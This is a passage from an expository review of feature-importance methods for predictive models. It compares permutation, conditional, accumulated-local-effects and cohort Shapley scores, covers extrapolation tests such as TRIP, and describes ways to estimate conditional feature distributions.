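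They ran the test 100 times in each setting, for random forests and for bagging, a related method. When they replaced the extra features with shuffled versions and retrained, the test gave false alarms far more than 5% of the time in many settings, especially with many extra features. The rate stayed close to 5% when the replacements were drawn from the true conditional distribution or were knockoffs, which are artificial columns built to imitate the correlations among the features.

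The extra features are noisy copies of useful ones, so splitting on them can help a forest when the original feature is not among the options at that split. Shuffling the copies removes this benefit, and the test wrongly counts the loss as evidence that they add new information. Hooker and colleagues say that tests based on dropping the features have the same weakness. They therefore regard condition-and-relearn importance as close to a gold standard, because it retrains the model and preserves the relations among features.

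### The objection that conditional measures understate importance

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, accept the criticism of extrapolation but reject the remedy. They think that understating the importance of correlated features is just as bad. In a linear model with standardised features, where the first two have correlation ρ and the third is independent, the conditional importance of feature 1 is proportional to

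$$\beta_1^2(1-\rho^2).$$

At a correlation of 0.95, less than a tenth of the squared coefficient remains, so an independent feature with a coefficient one third as large would rank higher. As the correlation approaches 1, the scores of both correlated features approach zero even if they have the largest coefficients in the model. An analyst who used the scores to find the model's main inputs would then miss both features.

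On-manifold Shapley values don't vanish in this way, but Zhu and Apley object that they give credit to unused features. If a model uses only the first of the two correlated features, the average squared Shapley value is $(1-\tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2)\beta_1^2$ for the used feature and $\tfrac14\rho^2\beta_1^2$ for the unused one. At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature scores about half as much as the used one, and at a correlation of 1 the scores are equal.

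Zhu and Apley also give up the requirement that scores add up to the variance of the predictions. Suppose two features have equal coefficients and a strong negative correlation, so that their effects nearly cancel in the data. The predictions then hardly vary, and scores that add up to this small variance would make both features look unimportant, even though both would matter if someone could change them separately. Miroshnikov and colleagues' model of two instruments has the same structure, but they worried about large contributions that cancel, while Zhu and Apley worry that the scores will hide such contributions.

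Their own measure builds on accumulated local effects, a technique for plotting how a feature affects predictions without moving records far from where they are. The analyst divides the range of feature j into K intervals with endpoints $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_K$, each containing about the same number of records. Every record stays in its own interval. The software moves its value of feature j from the lower end of the interval to the upper end, leaves its other features alone, and notes the change in the prediction. Averaging these changes within each interval and adding up the averages gives a curve:

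$$\hat g_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k}\big[f(z_k, x_{i,-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j})\big].$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records in interval k, and k(x) is the interval that contains x. The simplest importance score is the variance of this curve over the data. For a linear model, each step adds the coefficient β times the interval's width, so the score is β²Var(x), however strongly x is correlated with other features. A feature the model doesn't use scores zero because changing its value never changes the prediction. The calculation needs only two predictions per record for each feature, without retraining or a model of the feature distribution.

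Averaging can hide interactions. If a feature raises the prediction for half of the records in an interval and lowers it equally for the other half, the changes cancel and the curve stays flat. Zhu and Apley also propose path-based scores, which accumulate the changes along many separate paths through the data before calculating a variance. They report that these scores agree closely with off-manifold rankings when the fitted model extrapolates well. When it extrapolates badly, they find that the path-based scores agree better than the off-manifold ones with what they consider reasonable definitions of the truth, and vary less between small training samples.

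Those definitions of a correct answer are part of the dispute, and no simulation can decide between them. Zhu and Apley want to describe how a given model uses its inputs, so they expect equal scores for equal coefficients. Hooker and colleagues want to learn about the process behind the data and accept that a replaceable feature scores low. In the ten-feature example, Zhu and Apley's preferred score ranks x₁ level with x₃, while conditional importance ranks it below x₇.

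Taking small steps also doesn't fully remove the dependence on unrealistic inputs. If two continuous features are always equal, changing only one of them moves the input off the data manifold, however small the change. The models (1 − t)x₁ + t·x₂ make the same predictions on such data for every t, but their accumulated-local-effects scores differ. The scores are 1 and 0 times the feature's variance at t = 0, but 4 and 9 times the variance at t = 3, where the coefficients are −2 and 3. The method can score unused features at zero only because it measures how the model changes just outside the data, where chance details of training may determine the slope.

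It gives still less protection with yes-or-no features. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, the shortest step a method can take in x₁ is from 0 to 1, which turns (0,0) into (1,0).

### Shuffling what the other features can't predict

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) returned to conditional importance and looked for a simple way to generate realistic replacement values. An existing method predicts feature j from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the records, and adds them back to the predictions. Each record then gets a new value of feature j that still fits its other features.

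This can produce impossible values, though, when a feature is confined to a range. If a feature lies between 0 and 1 and the other features predict 0.95 for some record, adding an error of 0.2 from another record gives 1.15. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by first converting each feature to normal scores. A value at the 90th percentile, for example, becomes the 90th percentile of a normal distribution. They shuffle the prediction errors on this scale and convert the results back, so no replacement falls outside the feature's observed range. They prove that the new records follow the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes how the features depend on one another.

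They tested the method on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature formula, again with 2,000 records and 50 repetitions. They took the conditional importance of the formula itself as the truth. For x₁ and x₂, this falls from 0.1667 when they are independent to 0.0332 at a correlation of 0.9, close to the exact value of 0.034. In their table, the scores of the independent features also rise by about 5%, with x₃ going from 0.1667 to 0.1756. The true values for these features do not depend on the correlation between x₁ and x₂, so the table contains some estimation or scaling error.

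With ordinary shuffling, the linear model and the neural network gave x₁ and x₂ roughly the same scores as when they were independent, and only the forest inflated them. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, networks had also over-ranked the pair. Borgonovo and colleagues used different software, and their networks had a mean squared error of about 0.01, which is the variance of the noise, compared with 0.12 for the forest. The networks had evidently learned the linear formula almost perfectly and applied it correctly even where there were no data. Correlated features and a flexible model therefore don't always produce a large bias, because the model may learn a rule that also works outside the data.

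With the new replacements, the scores of the linear model and the network came close to the conditional truth, while those of the forest varied more. For the linear model and the network, the drop from about 0.167 to 0.033 comes from switching to a different definition of importance, since neither model had made much extrapolation error. The forest was the only model for which the new method also corrected a bias. The simulation was a favourable test because x₁ and x₂ follow a Gaussian copula, as the proof assumes.

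Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores of their own based on accumulated local effects. One averages the squared changes within intervals, so its size depends on how finely the analyst divides the range, and its values were far from the true conditional importance. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard but wrong if conditional importance is the truth.

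The authors then used a well-known data set of 506 records on house values in Boston. Its true importances are unknown, but it shows how large extrapolation errors can be. Their most accurate model was a linear regression that included products of every pair of features. For ZN, a measure of how much land is reserved for large lots, ordinary permutation importance was about 220. The variance of the house values is 84, so shuffling this one column made the model much worse than guessing the average value for every record. Shuffling also pairs large lots with high crime, a combination that Mase and colleagues single out as implausible in Boston.

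With the new replacements, ZN's score fell from 220 to 0.72, and the crime rate's score fell from about 95 to 0.65. The tax rate and access to highways became the most important features. Ordinary shuffling also produced many extreme predictions, which disappeared when the replacements took the other features into account. An analyst can compare the density of the predictions under the two methods as a quick check for extrapolation before relying on a score.

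The off-manifold Shapley values were equally strange. For one record, house 63, the actual value was 8.8 and the model predicted 6.0 (both in thousands of dollars). The tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The average house value is about 22.5, so the other features had to contribute about −464 in total to bring the prediction down to 6.0. The model predicted values near −1,000 for some of the spliced inputs used in this calculation.

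The forest's scores changed much less than the regression's, the reverse of what happened in the simulation. A tree predicts an average of outcomes from the training data, so a forest can't return −1,000 when every house has a positive value, but a regression with products of features can. In the simulation the true relationship was linear, so a linear model extrapolated perfectly and the forest didn't. The same learning method can therefore extrapolate reliably on one data set and not on another. Accuracy on held-out data doesn't show which will happen, since the Boston regression had the best test accuracy of the three models, explaining about 92% of the variance.

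The corrected scores also need caution. When Borgonovo and colleagues generated the replacements with knockoffs instead, after the same conversion to normal scores, ZN scored 54 rather than 0.72. Both procedures are meant to preserve ZN's dependence on the other features, yet their scores differ by a factor of 75. At least one must reproduce that dependence badly, which is possible because the proofs for both assume a Gaussian copula. Even if 0.72 were accurate, it would not mean that the regression hardly uses ZN, because of the compensation effect.

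### Explaining outliers

Frye and colleagues ran two simulations of Shapley values in which the failure doesn't depend on poor predictions by the model. One has two yes-or-no features, which they compare to the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. Severe cases tend to receive intensive treatment, and patients who receive it die more often overall. Among equally severe cases, though, intensive treatment slightly lowers mortality. A decision tree reproduced these probabilities exactly.

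Frye and colleagues averaged the Shapley values over the data to divide the model's accuracy between the features. Both features received positive shares on-manifold, but treatment received a negative share off-manifold, as if the model would be more accurate without it. The tree was right at every combination, so the negative share came from giving too much weight to rare combinations, such as mildly ill patients who had intensive treatment and died. One feature also received a large negative off-manifold share in a neural network that predicted the age of abalone from closely related weights and lengths.

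For the other simulation, on outlier detection, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 records with 20 features each. In 99% of the records, all 20 features were noisy measurements of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features measured the opposite value. An outlier might therefore have five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, a combination that is unusual even though each feature looks ordinary by itself.

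Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest, which flags a record as an outlier if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the others. It classified every record correctly at all the noise levels they tried, so a correct explanation should give the five largest Shapley values to the five features that break the pattern. They counted any other result as an error.

Off-manifold explanations were wrong for about a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise, and for about two thirds when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. On-manifold explanations were wrong far less often at every noise level. In one example, the off-manifold method gave x₇, a normal feature, a larger value than it gave three of the five abnormal features.

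The errors arise because splicing creates outliers. Suppose the calculation keeps eight of the normal features, all near 1, and takes the other twelve values from a random record. Half the time that record has a hidden value of 0, so the result has eight features near 1 and twelve near 0. The detector flags it even though none of the five abnormal values is present. Adding one of them then changes the output less than it should, so the features that caused the alarm get too little credit. On-manifold replacement fills in the other twelve features with values near 1, so the record stays ordinary until an abnormal value is added.

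A splice of eight ones and twelve zeros is an outlier in these data, and the detector is right to flag it. Better training would therefore not solve the problem, although Frye and colleagues attribute part of the error to uncontrolled behaviour off the manifold. Outlier detection is especially hard for off-manifold methods because the model's task is to recognise combinations that don't belong together, and these methods produce such combinations at every step.

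Their strict criterion counted an explanation as wrong if it ranked four of the five abnormal features at the top and the fifth in sixth place. A random choice of five of the twenty features would be right only once in 15,504 attempts on average. The off-manifold values therefore still carried a good deal of information about the cause of each alarm. The on-manifold values also had an advantage, because Frye and colleagues drew the replacements from the formulas that had generated the data.

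## Real data: Mase, Owen and Seiler's criticism and how often impossible inputs arise

Frye and colleagues could judge an explanation of an outlier because they had written the rule that produced the outlier. Nobody knows the rule behind house prices or criminal records, so researchers using real data can seldom prove a feature's score wrong. But they can measure how often splicing produces inputs unlike any real record, and how much the scores change when an analyst avoids those inputs.

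Mase and colleagues looked at both in the paper that introduced cohort Shapley, first circulated in 2019 and revised in September 2020. Their criticism starts with records whose fields contradict each other. Splicing two hospital records can produce one with different minimum and maximum oxygen levels but only one listed measurement. Combining the latitude of one house with the longitude of another can put a house in a lake. Training data contain few or no such records, so nothing in the data has corrected the model's predictions for them. More data could correct the predictions for improbable records, but not for impossible ones.

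Hooker and Mentch's simulations dealt only with improbable inputs. Mase and colleagues consider the harder case of impossible inputs. They conclude that investigators should be able to choose a measure that doesn't depend on such inputs, though in practice investigators will probably need several measures.

### Cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley uses only records that exist. For each feature, the analyst first decides which subjects count as similar to the target, the subject whose prediction needs explaining. For a yes-or-no feature, similar usually means equal. For a numerical feature, it can mean within a fixed distance of the target's value or within a percentage of it. Mase and colleagues want subject-matter experts to choose the distance. With a percentage, similarity need not be mutual. If the limit is 10%, an income of 90 is similar to a target of 100, but an income of 100 is not similar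 to a target of 90.

For each coalition S, the software then collects the subjects who are similar to the target on every feature in S, whatever their other features are. This group is the cohort $C_t(S)$. The empty coalition's cohort is the whole data set, and no cohort is ever empty, because the target is similar to itself. The coalition's value is the cohort's average prediction:

$$v_{\text{cohort}}(S) = \frac{1}{|C_t(S)|}\sum_{i \in C_t(S)} f(x_i).$$

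The last step puts these averages into the usual Shapley formula. Adding a feature to a coalition narrows the group without altering anyone's record, and a feature is important if learning its value changes the group's average a lot. If values of every feature count as similar only when they are equal, the result is the on-manifold value function estimated from matching rows. The distance limits extend it to continuous features.

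Take six subjects with two features each. Two of them have the features (1,1) and a prediction of 9, one has (1,0) and a prediction of 6, and three have (0,0) and a prediction of 2. For a target at (1,1), the cohorts are:

| Features kept | Predictions in the cohort | Average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 9, 9, 6, 2, 2, 2 | 5 |
| x₁ | 9, 9, 6 | 8 |
| x₂ | 9, 9 | 9 |
| both | 9, 9 | 9 |

Feature x₁ adds 3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after x₂, so its value is the average, 1.5. Feature x₂ adds 4 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after x₁, so its value is 2.5. The two values sum to 4, the difference between the target's prediction of 9 and the average of 5.

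No subject has the combination (0,1), and the calculation never uses the model's prediction there. An off-manifold calculation that keeps x₂ = 1 and draws x₁ from the six records uses that prediction in half of its queries. If the model returns c at (0,1), the off-manifold values are 3.25 − c/4 for x₁ and 0.75 + c/4 for x₂. The first feature is therefore more important when c is below 5, and the second when c is above 5. For example, the values are 2.75 and 1.25 when c = 2, but 1 and 3 when c = 9. None of the six records indicates what c should be.

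A feature's cohort values sum to zero over all the subjects. To summarize the whole data set, Mase and colleagues therefore use the squared difference between the cohort's average and the overall average as the coalition's value. The resulting feature scores, averaged over the subjects, add up to the variance of the predictions. In the example, the variance is 10, of which x₁ receives 5.5 and x₂ receives 4.5, the reverse of their order for the target at (1,1).

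### One district in Boston

Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with Baseline Shapley on the 506 Boston districts, the same data on which Borgonovo and colleagues got an absurdly large score by shuffling one column. Their model was XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees, with 13 features. For Baseline Shapley, they used the average of every feature as the reference input. They chose district 205 as the target because some of its splices would lie far from any real data, although they note that many other districts would have worked as well. They counted two values of a feature as similar if they differed by less than a tenth of the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles.

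With Baseline Shapley, the crime rate was the most important feature, and the only others that mattered much were the number of rooms and LSTAT (a measure of how many residents have low social status). With cohort Shapley, the leading features were the number of rooms, ZN (the share of land reserved for large lots) and LSTAT, and the crime rate was near the bottom.

Mase and colleagues trace the high score for crime to one splice that lies far from every real district. The model predicted a price of $14,170 there, compared with $28,380 for the district itself. They believe this prediction was unreliable and inflated the score, which is plausible from the plots, but they did not recompute the score without the splice. They give a second reason for the different rankings. Restricting the cohort to districts with a similar crime rate removes far fewer districts than restricting it by number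 of rooms, so the average moves less. Cohort Shapley can therefore give a feature a low score when its value is common, even if the model relies on that feature.

The choice of reference input also affects the comparison. The model's prediction for the averaged record is 13.43, while the average house value in the data is about 22.5. Baseline Shapley therefore divides a difference of about 15 among the features, while Cohort Shapley divides only about 6, if the model's predictions average close to the real values. The averaged record is also artificial, since some features take only whole numbers. Part of the disagreement about crime may therefore come from using one unusual reference input, and an off-manifold method that averages over real records might have given crime a lower score.

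The model hardly uses ZN, if at all, and ZN's Baseline Shapley value is zero, yet it ranks near the top with cohort Shapley. Districts with a high ZN rarely have a high LSTAT, so restricting the cohort to high-ZN districts also lowers its LSTAT, which the model does use. Mase and colleagues accept that their method does not escape the dilemma Kumar and colleagues described. The analyst still has to specify the distribution of the features by choosing the similarity rules.

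### How often artificial records look real

To measure how common unrealistic inputs are, Mase and colleagues generated artificial records by drawing each feature separately from its own column. They called a record realistic if at least one real subject was similar to it on every feature. For comparison, they held out 10%, 20% or 30% of the real records and checked how many of them had a similar subject among the rest. The results below are averages over 100 runs with a similarity limit of 0.2, or about a fifth of a feature's range.

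| Data set | Subjects | Features | Realistic among held-out real records | Realistic among artificial records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 1,045 | 6 | 90–96% | 86% |
| Boston districts | 506 | 13 | over 90% | about 13% |

The benchmark is needed because some real records fail the test when they are unlike any others in the sample. If the features were independent, the artificial records would pass as often as the held-out ones, so the gap between the two rates reflects dependence. The gap is between 4 and 10 percentage points for the Titanic and nearly 80 for Boston. Mase and colleagues expect part of the Boston gap to come from the larger number of features, since each one adds another chance for a mismatch. The rest comes from strong patterns such as the one between crime and large lots.

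These rates don't carry over directly to ordinary Shapley software. When the software keeps most of the target's values and takes the others from a single row, the result is usually closer to a real record. But the similarity rule is loose enough to accept some impossible records. A birth date shortly after the graduation date would pass if a real person had both dates within a fifth of the range. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the model's predictions at unrealistic inputs, which depends on how well the model extrapolates.

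In the Titanic data, the influence of unrealistic inputs also depends heavily on the reference input. Mase and colleagues divided one passenger's scores into the parts that came from realistic and unrealistic inputs. The unrealistic part was substantial when the reference was the average passenger, since no real passenger has an average value for sex. It was much smaller when every real passenger served as the reference in turn. Sex and ticket class would have remained the top two features no matter how the unrealistic part was reassigned. In data like these, an analyst can avoid most of the influence of unrealistic inputs without an on-manifold method.

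### Small cohorts and chosen thresholds

Cohorts shrink quickly as features are added. If a third of the subjects are similar to the target on each feature, and the features are independent, then matching on six features leaves, on average, fewer than one of the 506 Boston districts besides the target. Dependence among the features slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it. Once the target is alone in its cohort, further features add nothing, so the scores come mostly from small coalitions and from averages over a handful of subjects. Mase and colleagues admit that such averages may be poorly determined, but consider them much better determined than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs.

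The scores also depend on the similarity limits. If the limits are very narrow, no other subjects are similar to the target and all features get the same score, as Sundararajan and Najmi found with exact matching. If they are very wide, every cohort is the whole data set and every score is zero. Useful limits lie in between, and the data don't determine where. Wide limits also change what the scores explain. The scores add up to the average prediction in the smallest cohort minus the overall average, so if that cohort contains people with different predictions, the scores only partly explain the target's own prediction.

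Computing time also limits cohort Shapley, as it does any exact Shapley calculation. On a desktop computer, exact cohort Shapley values took 6 seconds for all the Titanic passengers, with 6 features, and about 23 minutes for all the Boston districts, with 13 features. Baseline Shapley took more than two and a half hours for Boston. Cohort Shapley was faster because it only averages predictions that the model has already made, but both methods become impractical as features are added.

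For larger problems, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, let features enter a coalition gradually. A subject who differs from the target on some feature loses weight little by little instead of leaving the cohort at once. The method moves all the features from fully off to fully on together and adds up each one's effect on the weighted average along the way. Its computation grows only in proportion to the number of subjects times the number of features. By their measure of performance, the approximation did nearly as well as exact cohort Shapley on a physics problem with 16 features. On a chemistry problem with 1,024 features, it did much better than random sampling.

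### The 2022 paper and the COMPAS data

*Variable importance without impossible data*, the 2022 paper, keeps the method but changes the argument for it. Mase and colleagues leave out district 205 and the counts of realistic records, and put more weight on fairness and on situations where nobody outside a company can run the model.

Mase, Owen and Seiler explain the method with three yes-or-no features. All eight combinations are equally common, except that (1,1,0) may be impossible. One model returns 1 for (1,1,0) and 0 for everything else. If (1,1,0) never occurs, the model predicts 0 for every real record, and cohort Shapley gives all three features a score of zero. An off-manifold calculation for the target (0,0,0) would recreate the impossible input by combining the target's x₃ = 0 with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 from (1,1,1). It would give the first two features −1/42 each and the third 1/21,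 even though the model's output never varies in the data.

The missing combination also affects their other model, x₁ − 2x₂, by giving a little credit to x₃, which the model doesn't use. For the same target, the cohort Shapley value of x₃ is zero when all eight combinations occur and 2/63, or about 0.03, when (1,1,0) is missing.

Mase and colleagues now present this credit as an advantage for studying discrimination. Their main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its formula is secret and does not use race. Journalists who investigated it collected its ratings for defendants in Broward County, Florida, along with each person's race, age, sex, number of prior arrests and type of charge. Methods that query the model can't be used here, but cohort Shapley needs only the ratings. It also works on the actual outcomes or on the errors (outcome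 minus prediction).

Among the 5,278 Black and White defendants, the value of race was positive for every Black defendant's prediction and negative for every White defendant's. For the errors, the average value of race was −0.036 among Black defendants and 0.054 among White defendants, so Black defendants reoffended less often than predicted and White defendants more often. Mase and colleagues estimated the sampling uncertainty by randomly reweighting the defendants 1,000 times, and both averages differed clearly from zero. These findings first appeared in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021), which the 2022 paper replaces.

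Cohort Shapley added very little information about the groups. The plain average error, which can be computed without an importance score, was −0.035 for Black defendants and 0.054 for White defendants, almost the same as the Shapley averages. The method is more informative about individuals. It gives each defendant a score for race with a range of uncertainty, and the analyst can list the people it compared the defendant with. Mase and colleagues regard that as essential when someone's treatment is in question. They add that these data are probably inadequate for judging the merits of COMPAS, which was built on more features than the journalists obtained. In their earlier paper, they also warn that a large score for a protected feature does not by itself prove redlining.

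The 2022 paper concedes that restricting the analysis to observed records relies on data cleaning to remove the impossible ones, since a mistyped record would otherwise count as real. It also grants that permutation importance is useful as a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a feature hardly changes the model's accuracy, the model probably makes little use of it, but a large drop in accuracy may come from either real reliance on the feature or bad extrapolation.

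Mase and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a similarity rule for each feature is a burden. They prefer it to the main alternative, training another model to fill in realistic values, because that model may itself need explaining. People can discuss similarity rules one feature at a time, such as a rule that groups defendants into three age bands, much more easily than they can inspect a neural network.

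### Negative shares in the abalone data

Frye and colleagues found a different symptom in measurements of abalone, a type of shellfish. They trained a neural network on eight features, including four weights and three lengths, to predict whether an animal was older or younger than the median age. The network was right in 78% of test cases.

As in their simulation of disease and treatment, they averaged Shapley values over the data to divide up the model's accuracy:

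$$\Phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\phi_i(f_y, x)\big].$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the predicted probability of the true class $y$. The scores add up to its average minus the average obtained by pairing predictions with labels at random. This second average is 0.5 when the two classes are equally common.

All the on-manifold scores were positive. The off-manifold scores were very different, and one was large and negative. The weights and lengths all increase with the animal's size, so splicing values from different animals easily produces one that is long and nearly weightless, or small and very heavy.

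Frye and colleagues report errors for the two value functions, from which we can roughly estimate how far apart the functions were. Given only the kept features, the on-manifold value is the guess at the full prediction with the lowest expected squared error. On the abalone data, the mean squared error in guessing the full prediction was 0.065 with off-manifold values and 0.020 with the better of two on-manifold estimates. The difference of 0.045 implies that, apart from sampling error, off-manifold coalition values typically missed the true on-manifold ones by at least 0.2, which is a large gap between two probabilities.

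The result doesn't show why the score was negative. One possible cause is too much weight on rare combinations, as in the simulation. Another is that the abalone network made erratic predictions for impossible animals. A negative share also isn't proof of an error, because a feature can make a model worse by leading it to fit noise. Retraining the network without the feature would have tested this directly, as Frye and colleagues did with the drug data.

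### The TRIP test for extrapolation

An analyst can also check for extrapolation before deciding whether a slower method is worthwhile. Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed such a check for permutation importance in random forests, called the Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation (TRIP).

A tree's prediction comes from the training records in the same final branch, or leaf, as the input, so the test measures how far away those records are. Let $L_k(x)$ be the training records that share a leaf with x in tree k, and d the distance between two records. For a forest of T trees, the average distance is

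$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{T}\sum_{z \in L_k(x)} d(x,z)}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}|L_k(x)|}.$$

This distance is above zero for ordinary records too, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers independent of the other features. Shuffling this column leaves the joint distribution of the records unchanged, so it causes no additional extrapolation. The software shuffles the feature of interest and the random column separately and compares the two resulting distances for each record. It then repeatedly swaps, at random within each pair, which distance is assigned to which column. The p-value is the share of these repetitions in which the average difference is more extreme than the one observed. A small p-value means that shuffling the feature moved records away from the training data.

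In the simulations, the outcome was the sum of eight features plus a little noise, and each data set had 500 records. In one setting, two features were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.75, and the other six were uniform and independent. The correlated features had p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The correlated features' permutation importance was also much higher than their conditional importance, which Foote and Krizanc treat as the true importance.

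Extrapolation does not explain all of that gap. Even if the forest had learned the formula perfectly, permutation importance would be 2 for each correlated feature and conditional importance 0.875, because the two measures define importance differently. Their second setting gives clearer evidence because both measures would be exactly 1 for the true formula. The two related features in that setting were the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated even though each determines the other's size but not its sign. For the forest, permutation importance was again much higher than conditional importance, so the difference must come from the forest's extrapolation or from error in the conditional estimate. The test flagged both features, which a check for correlation would have missed.

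In a third setting, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. With the true formula, all eight would have had the same permutation importance, so ranking the independent ones last was an error by either definition. The p-values again separated the correlated features from the independent ones. When the correlation within one group was only 0.25, the results were ambiguous. The middle half of that group's p-values ran from about 0.3 to 0.75, and the scores were hardly inflated.

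Foote and Krizanc then trained a forest to identify the grape variety of 178 Italian wines from 13 chemical and physical measurements. Permutation importance exceeded conditional importance most for proline, flavonoids, colour intensity and alcohol, and the test gave these features lower p-values than those where the gap was small, such as ash and malic acid. Since the true importances are unknown, this agreement shows only that the test predicts where the two measures differ.

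The p-value also depends on the number of records, so it doesn't measure the size of the bias, and Foote and Krizanc advise against treating 0.05 as a strict cut-off. Even slight extrapolation could change the order of features with similar scores. Foote and Krizanc leave open how much the results depend on the choice of distance measure.

The test fails when there are many features. Foote and Krizanc tried up to 250 features with 50 to 150 records. As they added features, the p-values of dependent features rose because all the distances became similar. Other distance measures didn't prevent this, and larger samples helped only slightly. A high p-value is therefore reassuring only when there are few features.

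For gene data, they started with measurements of 12,600 genes in patients with and without prostate cancer, kept the 630 that varied most, and reduced these to seven components, using a method that limits each component to relatively few genes. The three components with the lowest p-values also had the largest gaps between permutation and conditional importance, and were more strongly correlated with the other components. With only 34 test records, none of the p-values was strong evidence of extrapolation. The scores also apply to groups of genes rather than single genes.

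## The cost of staying on the manifold: estimating conditional distributions

If shuffling a column causes extrapolation, as in the TRIP simulations with correlated features, an analyst can instead use replacement values that fit the rest of the record. Shuffling needs no model beyond the one under study, but conditional importance requires estimating one conditional distribution for each feature. On-manifold Shapley values require one for every coalition of features except the empty and full ones. That is 2^d − 2 distributions for d features, or more than a million for twenty features.

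### Too many coalitions, too few matches

Off-manifold Shapley values involve just as many coalitions, but one pool of records supplies the replacement values for all of them. Both approaches can also save work by sampling coalitions. Kernel SHAP, a method from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, treats the Shapley values as the solution of a weighted regression. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, set out the details. The software looks for the scores φ that minimise

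$$\sum_{S} k(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad k(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. Because the weights are uneven, the software can draw coalitions in proportion to their weights and skip most of them. An on-manifold calculation still has to estimate v(S) for each coalition it draws.

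Exact matching on the kept features worked for Frye and colleagues' ten yes-or-no features, but the number of matching records falls quickly as more features are kept. If the features are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a data set of 1,000 records contains about 31 matches on five features and about one on ten. If even one of the kept features is continuous, there is usually no exact match.

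Shapley values are hard to compute exactly even when the data distribution is known. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that with independent features, computing them is as hard as computing the model's average prediction, which is easy for linear regression and decision trees but intractable for logistic regression. With dependent features, the problem is intractable even for trivial classifiers if the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which one variable influences all the others and they are otherwise unrelated. Practical methods therefore approximate, and they differ mainly in what they assume about the data.

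### Assuming a shape for the distribution

Aas and colleagues' simplest method assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. The analyst estimates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ from the training data. Write S for the kept features and R for the rest. Given the kept values, the missing features are also normal, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{R\mid S}=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{R\mid S}=\Sigma_{RR}-\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

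If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.9, the replacement values of x₂ for a case with x₁ = 2 have a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Off-manifold draws would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The method takes little compute because one mean vector and one covariance matrix give the distributions for all coalitions. But many features are not normally distributed. For example, a normal distribution fitted to the number of prior arrests can produce fractions and negative numbers.

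A Gaussian copula keeps each feature's distribution and uses the normal distribution only to model the dependence between features. The software first converts every value to a normal score, as Borgonovo and colleagues did when they redrew a single feature. It then draws the missing scores with the formulas above and converts them back. Each replacement value stays within its feature's observed range, but the combinations can still be wrong. *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) describes the Gaussian copula as flexible about the individual features but restrictive about their dependence.

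A Gaussian copula can fail badly, as it does with the sine and cosine of a random angle, which Foote and Krizanc used to test TRIP. If the sine is 0.9, the cosine must be about 0.44 or −0.44. But the two features are uncorrelated, and so are their normal scores, so the copula treats them as independent. It draws the cosine from its full range and produces off-manifold values, even though the method is meant to stay on the manifold.

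Vine copulas are more flexible. They build the joint distribution from many two-feature copulas, some of which apply only after conditioning on other features, and the analyst can fit each one without assuming a particular shape. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, both the number of pairs to fit and the work for each draw grow with the square of the number of features. Analysts can reduce both by treating the higher-order pairs as independent, but this ignores some dependence.

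### Borrowing values from similar records

If the data look nothing like a normal distribution, an analyst can take replacement values from records that resemble the case. Aas and colleagues measure the distance between the case x and training record i on the kept features only, scaled by their covariance, and turn it into a weight:

$$D_i^2=\frac{(x_S-x_{i,S})^{\top}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,(x_S-x_{i,S})}{|S|},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

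The coalition's value is then a weighted average of predictions, in which each record supplies the missing features:

$$\hat v(S)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_S,\,x_{i,R})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

To save time, the software can use only the closest records, such as those that account for 90% of the total weight.

The bandwidth σ determines which records count as similar to the case. If σ is small, the estimate depends on a few close records and varies a lot from sample to sample. Increasing σ reduces this variation but gives more weight to distant records whose values don't fit the case, and the estimate approaches the off-manifold value. Aas and colleagues chose σ with a statistical criterion that balances the two errors. In principle, the software should repeat that choice for every coalition and every case. They found this too slow, so they let coalitions of the same size share a bandwidth. That was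 still slow, so they also tried a fixed value of 0.1.

As with cohort Shapley, close records become scarce as the coalition grows. For normally distributed features and a case at their centre, the average weight of a training record is

$$\Big(1+\frac{1}{|S|\sigma^2}\Big)^{-|S|/2}.$$

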